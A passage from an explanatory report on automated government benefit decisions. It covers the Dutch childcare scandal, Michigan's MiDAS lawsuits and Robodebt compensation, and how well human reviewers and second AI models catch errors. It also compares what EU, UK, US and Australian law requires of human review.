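In January 2021 the Council's president acknowledged that the courts had gone along with the failures of the legislature and government for too long, and had cared more about consistency than about people's circumstances. He also said that lower courts had offered little resistance. That is hard to reconcile with Bouwmeester's statement that the Council consistently overruled them, unless only a few judges tried. The president said the Council should have done more with the lower courts' attempts to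 resist, such as one by the Rotterdam court in 2013.

### The Michigan lawsuits

In January 2017, Judge Robert Cleland issued the first court order to protect Michigan claimants generally. It barred the state from collecting from people accused during the nearly two years of automatic findings unless staff reviewed each case individually, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state had agreed to the order in advance. The automatic findings had ended 17 months earlier, but until the order the agency could still collect the debts they had created.

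Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in the Michigan courts, arguing that it had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a chance to respond. They had six months to bring their claims, and an appeals court ruled in 2017 that they were too late. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the six months began only when the state first took a person's property, so Bauserman and one of the others had sued in time. If the period had started with the agency's notices of December 3, 2014, Bauserman's deadline would have been June 3, 2015, 13 days before the agency took his refund.

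In its second ruling, in July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution. Courts cannot award damages, however, if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority held that neither exception applied to the MiDAS claims. The agency's ordinary appeals process dealt with entitlement to benefits and could not compensate anyone for the way the agency had taken their money. Two of the three dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that let courts award damages in some cases, and thought the MiDAS claims did not meet it. The court did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights,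 and sent the case back to the lower court.

Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued mainly in federal court and had less success. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the questionnaires did not properly tell people what the agency suspected them of. The later notices adequately explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but the court held that these came too late because the agency had already demanded repayment and imposed penalties. The court could not yet rule in the claimants' favor because it was unclear how far these faults had affected them, but it allowed their claims against two senior officials, Sharon Moffet-Massey and Stephen Geskey, to go ahead.

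A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2023 (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reprinted by FindLaw) and gave both officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. An earlier ruling had let the claims proceed on the understanding that MiDAS cut off people's current benefits without warning. But the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had all stopped drawing benefits before the agency accused them. They lost money only months or years later, after the agency had sent notices giving them 30 days to appeal. The judges found no previous case from which the officials would have known that such a procedure was inadequate, and they did not decide whether it was.

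The Michigan Supreme Court and the federal appeals court both treated the harm as happening when the state took the money rather than when MiDAS recorded the fraud. Bauserman had therefore sued in time. The same reasoning meant that the agency had sent the *Cahoo* claimants its notices before the harm, although several of them said they had not seen the notices or had not known what they were about.

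### From the first warning to the halt

Warnings had reached officials in all three places well before the practice ended.

| | Early warning | End of the practice | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | July 2014: a department lawyer questions the accuracy of the debts | November 2019: the department stops raising averaged debts | 5 years 4 months |
| Michigan | May 2014: a consultant reports that source documents are missing | August 2015: the agency ends automatic fraud findings | 15 months |
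| Netherlands | 2013: the Ombudsman reports on the harm from repayment demands | October 2019: the Council of State reinterprets the law | About 6 years |

These periods are only roughly comparable, because the early warnings differed. The Australian lawyer had identified the central fault before the scheme began, while Michigan's consultant had noticed one problem among several. Michigan stopped soonest, after employees told the agency's director what MiDAS was doing. But by then, automation had allowed the agency to make tens of thousands of fraud findings in 15 months.

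In Australia and the Netherlands, the practice ended only when the legal argument for it failed. By then the tribunal, the ombudsmen and complainants had supplied plenty of evidence of harm, but officials could answer that the law allowed or even required it. This suggests that an equally inaccurate but lawful scheme might have lasted longer. Carney doubts that a legal Robodebt would have ended without a change of government.

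### Paying people back

The first Australian settlement is usually valued at about A$1.8 billion, but little of that was compensation for harm. The government had collected only A$751 million of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, so roughly A$1 billion of the settlement was cancelled debt that people had not paid. Most of the rest was refunds to people who had paid. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, most members of the class action received only nominal payments, based on what they had paid toward the debts and the interest they had lost. Many other people affected by the scheme did not qualify.

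In a second settlement, which was supposed to make up for this, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. The people who led the class action will receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000 for their years of trouble. Carney puts the full cost at A$548.5 million, and the difference presumably covers legal fees and administration.

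In September 2026 the government announced a law to exempt these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. It expected people to receive their money by the end of the year. The income-test exemption matters because many recipients probably still depend on benefits. If a payment of A$3,800 counted as income, Centrelink might reduce a person's benefit, or raise a new debt if she forgot to report the payment.

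Michigan settled Bauserman's case for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency took his tax refund. Carr reports that about 3,000 people will share the money, an average of nearly $6,700 before any legal fees. The state had already refunded the benefits and penalties it had wrongly collected. The settlement compensated people for what they suffered in the meantime, such as losing a home or a car.

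The agency had reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, so most of the people it had wrongly accused were not part of the settlement. Some had paid nothing before the agency withdrew the accusation. The six-month limit probably excluded others, as it did the third claimant in Bauserman's case, Karl Williams. Someone who lost a tax refund in early 2014 and heard about the lawsuit in late 2015 was already too late to bring their own claim.

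### Compensation without checking

The Dutch government was much more generous, paying each recognized victim €30,000 or more. When the scheme began in 2020, the government expected several thousand victims. It has since compensated about 44,000 people.

According to NL Times, the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the people compensated as victims were not really victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation operation and on internal emails and memos. If the number is right, the government spent at least €600 million on people who did not qualify.

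The dispute is about whether the tax office sent parents a "stop letter" before stopping their benefit. The government decided that stopping it without a letter was unfair, because parents then had no chance to show that they were not committing fraud. Many parents said they had never received one, and the government believed them. NRC's sources said officials had warned from the start that the tax office's records showed it had sent letters to many of these parents. Successive ministers knew about the records but did not let claims staff use them. Earlier in 2026, the government's own auditors had concluded that the records were accurate beyond doubt.

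The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It said nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. The ministry said it had given priority to what parents said because the letter records were widely assumed at the outset to be incomplete. The responsible minister later objected that the records do not show whether or how a parent replied.

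The minister has a point. A record of mailing does not prove that anyone read the letter, as Michigan's returned mail showed. A parent who did read it may have been wronged in another way. If Marieke had received a stop letter, the office would still have reclaimed €10,000 from her over a missing €500. NRC's figure of 20,000 therefore seems to be an estimate of how many parents failed one particular test, and some of them may deserve compensation for other reasons.

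The government had good reason to avoid accusing the same parents again, but this does not justify ignoring the records. The tax office had once treated a gap in a parent's paperwork as proof against her, and the recovery operation accepted a parent's statement without comparing it with the file. In both cases officials did not look at evidence that was available to them. The recovery operation's mistake was far less cruel, since a wrongly compensated family does not lose its home, but it cost a great deal of public money and now exposes thousands of parents, including real victims, to renewed suspicion.

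The government could have used the letter records as a reason to look further. If a parent said no letter had come but the records showed one, an official could have opened her file to see whether the letter had come back, whether she had answered it, and whether anyone had assessed her case individually. With nearly 70,000 applicants, these checks would have taken longer than many of them could wait. The government could have reduced that problem by paying a smaller sum at once and the rest after the check.

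## How many errors a second check can catch

Checking each Dutch parent's claim would have taken staff time and kept families waiting. Whether a check is worth the extra work and delay depends on how many mistakes it catches and how many correct results it overturns.

Suppose a computer produces N flags, and a share p of them are right. If the agency acts on all of them, it takes N(1 − p) wrong actions. Now suppose a reviewer looks at each flag first. The reviewer clears a wrongly flagged person with probability s, and mistakenly clears a rightly flagged one with probability f. The number of wrong actions falls to:

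N(1 − p)(1 − s)

The number of real cases that the agency misses rises by Npf.

In a hypothetical case, a system flags 10,000 people for overpayments, and 60 percent of the flags are right. Without a check, the agency acts wrongly against 4,000 people. If a reviewer clears half of the wrong flags and 5 percent of the right ones, 2,000 wrong actions remain and the agency misses 300 real overpayments. It then acts against 7,700 people, 74 percent of whom owe the money.

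| Reviewer | s | f | Wrong actions left | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 4,000 | 0 |
| Someone who gets payroll records | 50% | 5% | 2,000 | 300 |
| Someone who clears every second case unread | 50% | 50% | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The careless reviewer in the last row spares as many innocent people as the careful one, but 40 percent of the remaining actions are still wrong, the same share as with no reviewer. The number of cases a reviewer clears is therefore a poor measure of how well a check works. An agency needs to know how far s exceeds f, and few agencies have measured either. HMRC's payroll check had an s of about 27 percent in the pilot, but nobody published its f.

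### Reviewers who see only the same data

A reviewer who opens the file of Ruth, the warehouse worker, sees only the information that triggered the flag: she earned $26,000 that year and reported no earnings while on benefits. Her file would look the same if she had worked all year and hidden it.

The reviewer therefore can't treat the two people differently. If she approves every decision that fits the record, she approves both, and s is close to zero. If she doubts the method and clears some people anyway, she clears honest and dishonest claimants at the same rate, so f rises as fast as s. Writing to the warehouse would help her tell them apart in a way that spending more time with the file would not.

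Rereading a file can still catch mistakes in how someone handled the information in it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated an AI tool that reads applications for SNAP, the US food assistance program, and flags possible errors before the state pays. The simulation assumed the tool could detect wages a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the applicant had never mentioned.

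That limit had a large effect. Under a 2025 federal law, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6 percent or more. In the simulation, 27 states and other jurisdictions started at or above that level, and staff who checked the tool's flags brought 19 of them below it. When Chohlas-Wood let the tool detect only mistakes of policy, data entry and calculation, 14 fell below 6 percent. When the tool could also detect information that applicants had left out, all 27 did. These results come from assumptions about a tool that nobody has tested on real case files, but they show how much a check depends on the evidence available.

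### When a check pays for itself

Let c be the cost of one check, h the harm that a wrong action does, and m the loss from missing a real case. Checking a flag is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × s × h > c + p × f × m

Chohlas-Wood priced reviewers' time at $40 an hour and allowed 5 minutes to check a specific discrepancy, or 10 minutes to search one part of a file. These times are plausible when the file is on the reviewer's screen. In one state that tried such reviews, experienced staff checked an applicant's income in under 5 minutes.

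Getting payroll records from an employer takes longer. If each check takes an hour of staff time, 10,000 checks cost $400,000. At the rates above, they prevent 2,000 wrong actions but cause the agency to miss 300 real debts. If those debts average $1,000, the total cost is $700,000, or $350 for each wrong action prevented. Ruth's false debt was $5,200, so the check is easily worth making.

A quick reread can cost more per wrong action prevented than a slower check. If staff spent 10 minutes rereading each file and caught 2 percent of the wrong flags, they would prevent 80 wrong actions at a cost of about $67,000, or $833 each. That is more than twice as much per action as the payroll check.

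The agency pays c and m, while Ruth bears most of h. If she pays a debt she doesn't owe, the agency may record the money as a success. An agency that counts only its own budget can therefore conclude that hardly any check is worth its cost. The new SNAP rule partly corrects this, because the error rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments. But the US Department of Agriculture estimates that rate from reviews of households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families the state wrongly turned away.

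### Whether people correct a computer's advice

Even a reviewer with good evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation because a computer produced it, and to look less hard for other evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to Skitka and colleagues' 1999 experiments on flying, in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

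Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment and the 904 in the second followed the algorithm and the expert about equally. In the second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

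The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The civil servants did not favor the algorithm over the expert either, and their responses showed no ethnic pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their results are reassuring about whether people favor algorithms over experts, but people may still follow both too readily.

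Ben Green was much more pessimistic about the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that the vast majority of research shows people failing to oversee algorithms reliably. He also argued that policies requiring human oversight cause harm themselves, because they make officials feel safe adopting a flawed system and let its vendors and sponsors escape blame for the results.

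Little of that research involved people who work with benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, have since run a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide their claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each caseworker, from 53 to 100 percent.

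Overall, caseworkers scored 49 percent without the chatbot and 70 percent with it. To measure the effect of wrong advice, the researchers compared answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
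| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The row for easy questions is the most worrying, although it covers only four questions. Three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers answered correctly, but most of those who saw a wrong suggestion did not. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers given wrong advice did slightly worse than random guessing, which would get 20 to 25 percent right.

For these caseworkers, s was 18.5 percent and f was 27 percent. The formula doesn't fit exactly, because someone could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer. But on questions like these, anyone given advice that was right more than about 40 percent of the time would have done better to follow it blindly than to judge it as the caseworkers did.

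They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was, and they reported following it about 70 percent of the time regardless of its quality. Similarly, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, those who trusted it more gave fewer right answers when it was wrong. Those who thought the question would be hard for a chatbot did better.

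### Overrides that made decisions worse

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. When Gosciak and colleagues gave caseworkers a chatbot that was never wrong, the caseworkers still answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. If an AI system is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer will see 19 correct findings that they could wrongly overturn for every error they could fix.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and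 the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

One group of 460 chose alone. Another 477 saw grades from an AI system that used gender and nationality to predict performance and favored men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The remaining 474 saw grades from a system that used neither. The researchers told both groups that saw grades how their system treated gender and nationality, and showed them how each characteristic affected the grade.

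The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system's advice.

Yet the advice still influenced the professionals enough to spread discrimination. Those choosing alone tended to favor women, those with the fair system favored neither sex, and those with the discriminatory system favored men. Even with the fair system, Germans and Italians still preferred people of their own nationality. The professionals therefore rejected the advice often enough to lose money, but not in the cases where rejecting it would have prevented discrimination.

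The professionals had little to add to the advice, because the discriminatory system had already used everything they saw about an applicant and the fair system had left out only gender and nationality. Judges sometimes have more to add. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on courts where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. People given such advice usually do worse than the algorithm alone, but one study found some judges who did better. Adding details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, helped the researchers predict these judges' decisions more accurately, but not those of the judges who did worse. The successful judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, much as a caseworker would use payroll records.

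### What helps reviewers find errors

The order in which a reviewer sees information can matter. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can rely on the advice. For example, the screen may hide the recommendation until the person has recorded a first answer. In their 2021 experiment with 199 people, such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked these designs least, so an agency that chose software based on staff opinions would probably reject them.

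Explanations help if they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people maze puzzles with an AI system's solution. Participants accepted fewer wrong solutions when the explanation was easy to check or when a right answer paid more. A list of weights like the one the European professionals saw is hard to check. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The same article notes that child welfare staff have corrected wrong scores, perhaps because they also had information about the family.

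A link to the payslip is more useful to a benefits reviewer than a paragraph on how the program calculated the debt, because she can check the payslip herself.

Training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public, and concluded that training in decision-making and AI reduces the risk. However, people who enter a military academy probably differ from the public in other ways.

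The best evidence on time comes from a randomized trial in Colorado, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the state's unemployment adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from workers who had quit their jobs. In alternate weeks, an AI language model helped the adjudicators by drafting follow-up questions for the worker and the employer. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

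The model made no detectable difference to the overall quality of the adjudicators' questions and saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, although all eight adjudicators called it useful. Two adjudicators had written weaker questions than their colleagues but caught up when they used the model. They said it often suggested topics they would have missed.

More strikingly, the reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those that staff had originally sent in the same cases, by 56 percent to 26 percent. The adjudicators had no backlog, saw all the relevant facts on one screen and knew that researchers would study their work. They may also have been better than average. The trial can't separate these causes, but it suggests that an agency might gain as much by giving staff more time as by giving them a model.

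A reviewer's authority to overrule a tool is harder to test. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers, who formally make the final decision. A caseworker who disagrees may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then examine, while one who agrees can move on to the next case. The study describes this as a way oversight could fail but does not measure how often it does. The remedy would be to ask for reasons in both cases, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing.

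An agency can also measure its own reviewers by copying the method of the Los Angeles trial. It could mix 100 findings it knows are wrong and 100 it knows are right into their ordinary work, then withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If the reviewers clear 50 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, s is about 50 percent, give or take 10 points, and f is about 5 percent. Walter (2023) argues that governments should rely on human oversight only where they have proved that it prevents harm in the case at hand, and a test like this would supply that proof. None of these trials established whether regular test cases also make reviewers more careful.

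### When the finding is a written draft

Michigan's MiDAS produced a label and a sum of money. A language model can write two pages that summarize the evidence, cite the law and conclude that Ruth must repay $5,200. A good draft is easier to check than a bare label because it gives reasons. But the model determines which facts the draft includes, and a reviewer who reads only the draft can't see what was left out.

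Suppose Ruth appeals and says at the hearing that she left the warehouse in June. The draft ruling includes the fact that she "confirmed annual earnings of $26,000" but omits her departure. Every sentence in the draft is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong. A referee who heard Ruth speak may notice the omission, but someone who checks the draft only for errors of law and grammar will not.

Nevada's employment agency is introducing a Google AI system to process unemployment appeals, after low accuracy delayed the project, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that writing a ruling by hand took three hours on average and that the system can produce one within five minutes. According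 to the news aggregator Ground News, the contract requires a 90 percent success rate, and two state workers will verify each draft before a referee signs it.

If 90 percent success means that nine drafts in ten are right, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts. If each worker caught half of the errors independently of the other, 250 wrong drafts would reach the referee. But the workers read the same draft, and the second is likely to miss an omission subtle enough to get past the first. If the second caught only a fifth of what the first missed, 400 would reach the referee.

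A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the state can save as much time as it hopes only if the review is very cursory. This is partly right. A referee who has just held the hearing might check a draft fairly quickly against her notes, but workers who were not there would have to read the transcript and documents, which was presumably much of the work that took three hours. Mistakes at this stage are also hard to undo because, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out, a Nevada court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

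Britain's Home Office has piloted a similar tool, which summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with a summary took 23 minutes less to review transcripts than a comparison group, a reduction of 32 percent. In a sample of cases, the quality of decisions was similar in the two groups.

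However, technical specialists had read every summary before the officials saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilots can't show whether the officials would have noticed the faulty ones. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search as many as 50 pages for its source. Only 26 users answered the survey, and about six of them (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

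Open Rights Group, a campaign group, reports in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the tool went into full use in April 2026. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law information service, the summaries may filter out crucial information, and the Home Office neither shows asylum seekers the summaries nor tells them that it will use AI. Asylum seekers, who are the most likely to spot a missing fact, therefore cannot check the summaries.

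Omissions are more likely in complicated cases, where officials most want a summary. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace the themes of a case over time but could not correctly identify which of the caseworkers' notes were relevant to a family's goals. The models did worse as cases grew more complex.

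Colorado's use of a language model carries less risk than Nevada's because the model drafts questions rather than findings. A pointless question wastes a few minutes of the employer's time, but asking the warehouse when Ruth left leads the adjudicator to the evidence that clears her.

### A second AI model as the check

An agency short of staff may want a second model to check the first. Suppose the first model writes 10,000 findings and 1,000 are wrong. If the second model is also wrong 10 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will be wrong on only 100 of those 1,000. The agency could send every disagreement to a person and catch at least 900 of the errors.

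*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same family shared many of their errors. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing both models with better ones would reduce the number of mistakes but might make the second model less likely to catch those that remain.

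*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

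Suppose the second model is wrong about 600 of the first model's 1,000 errors instead of 100. If it gives the same wrong answer in 87 percent of those 600 cases, the two models agree on 522 wrong findings, and no person looks at them. In that case s is about 48 percent, compared with 90 percent or more for independent models. The check is still useful, as long as the agency doesn't treat agreement between the models as proof.

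A second model can catch more errors if it has different evidence. One model might draft a finding from the match while another compares the draft with payroll records from the employer. Even if the two models were identical, the second could discover that Ruth's wages stopped in June, which neither could tell from her annual total alone.

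## What current law requires of human review

The main laws on automated decisions give people a right to have an official review a decision, but they don't require the agency to compare a finding with payroll records or any other second source. They mostly leave the agency to choose what evidence the official sees.

The relevant European Union laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Britain rewrote its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions in 2025. In the United States, federal agencies that use AI must follow Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025.

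| Rule | Check against a second source | Notice before the harm | Reviewer able to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No specific duty | No | Yes, if the person asks |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but two people must confirm a remote biometric identification | The agency must tell people it uses AI, with no set waiting period | Yes |
| British law since February 2026 | No specific duty | No | Yes, if the person asks |
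| US memorandum | No specific duty | No | Yes, through human review and appeal where appropriate |

None of these rules sets out what an agency may conclude when a person does not reply. An agency can therefore make a default finding under any of them, unless another law forbids it.

### Article 22 and the two court rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit clearly has such an effect. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorizes, and a benefits agency would normally rely on the last. The authorizing law must contain suitable safeguards. According to the EU's Court of Justice, these include at least the rights to have a person intervene, to give one's side and to contest the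 decision.

A European government could therefore pass a law that let a computer stop the benefit of Ruth, the warehouse worker, as long as she could then ask an official to review the decision. Article 22 would not require the official to write to the warehouse or the agency to wait for Ruth's answer.

Other parts of the GDPR might help Ruth. Agencies must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and under Article 18 a person who disputes the data can ask the agency to restrict their use while it checks. But that right has exceptions, including one for important public interests. Ruth would also have to know which figure was wrong before she could dispute it. National administrative law may also entitle her to a hearing.

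In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a public agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

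Three years before the SCHUFA ruling, the Dutch data protection authority decided that the tax office's risk model fell outside Article 22. That decision would probably still stand after the ruling, because a high score only led to a manual check. The outcome could be different if officials had rejected nearly every application with a high score.

The court's February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria is more useful to someone like Ruth. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. The company might, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed the details were trade secrets, it would have to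 give them to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much to disclose.

For Ruth, an adequate explanation would be that the agency had spread her $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, and that she would owe nothing if she had earned it all by June. She could spot the mistake at once. However, the right to an explanation applies only when she asks, and by then the agency may already be taking her money.

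### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, most AI systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, are high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

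These duties come fairly close to requiring meaningful human review. They do not mention time, though an agency that gave its reviewers two minutes per file could hardly claim to support them. A bigger gap is that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the official to seek evidence beyond the file, even when it contains only Ruth's annual income.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by comparing a face on a street camera with a watch list, the act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can set this rule aside in policing, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, two people who compare the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. The act does not require two-person confirmation for benefit claims, so a system could flag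 a Dutch family for a €10,000 repayment and a single official could approve it.

Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2, 2030, to comply. The package does not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the package delays the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Claimants can therefore probably make little use of Article 86 until late 2027.

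### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, but four new articles replaced it on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox (2026), *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old rule banned fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions, while the new articles generally allow them with safeguards. The change is not retroactive, so the old rule still governs decisions from HMRC's 2025 Child Benefit rollout.

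Organizations must tell people that they use automated decisions, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the result, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Inside Privacy (2026) reported that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called this "a right of challenge with safeguards" in draft guidance.

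Such a right mainly helps people who know about a decision and can respond to it. HMRC wrongly stopped some families' Child Benefit. The right would have helped them get the money back, which most did anyway, but the four safeguards would not have made HMRC check payroll records before stopping the payments. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* criticized the bill for removing the protection in Article 22 and doubted that its safeguards were good enough.

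The new wording is an improvement in one respect, because it counts a decision as fully automated unless a person had meaningful involvement in it. The rules should therefore still apply when an official signs a list of debts without reading the files. How much involvement is enough will depend largely on guidance. Regulations that took effect on May 12, 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, also plans to examine automated decisions by public bodies, Local Government Lawyer reported.

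### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and arrange suitable human oversight. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer waived them in writing.

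People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum sets no waiting period before the agency acts. The 2024 memorandum it replaced went further on notice, directing agencies to inform people when AI led to an adverse decision about them.

Older American rules are stricter than the newer AI rules about checking facts. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 still requires agencies to verify the results of a benefits match and notify the person affected, whether or not the match involves AI. The Labor Department's guidance on unemployment insurance also still applies, with or without AI. An agency that follows only the newer AI rules could therefore break the older ones.

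### Australia after recommendation 17.1

Australian law has let computers decide social security cases since 2001. The head of the department may arrange for a program to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 laws that authorize automated decisions, some of which contain no safeguards.

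The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under recommendation 17.1, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their automated processes in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested, in recommendation 17.2, giving a new or existing body the power to audit these processes.

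Publishing the rules might well have stopped Robodebt early. If the department had published its averaging method in 2016, a social security lawyer could have compared it with the act's fortnightly income test in an afternoon. The path to review mattered less because people could already appeal. The recommendation does not include a duty to check facts with an employer, so if Robodebt had been lawful, a department could have met all three conditions and still sent Ruth a false debt.

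The government committed to considering such a law and consulted on one until January 2025. In the meantime, it has made smaller changes. In guidance for officials who draft legislation, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) called it good practice to require that people be told when a system has made a decision about them. By March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) expected new provisions on automated decisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards.

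From December 10, 2026, organizations must also describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). Few claimants will read these policies, which are general and would not show Ruth how the agency had calculated her debt. The government has agreed to create a right to request meaningful information about such decisions. But it did not mention that right when it announced further privacy reforms in the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026).

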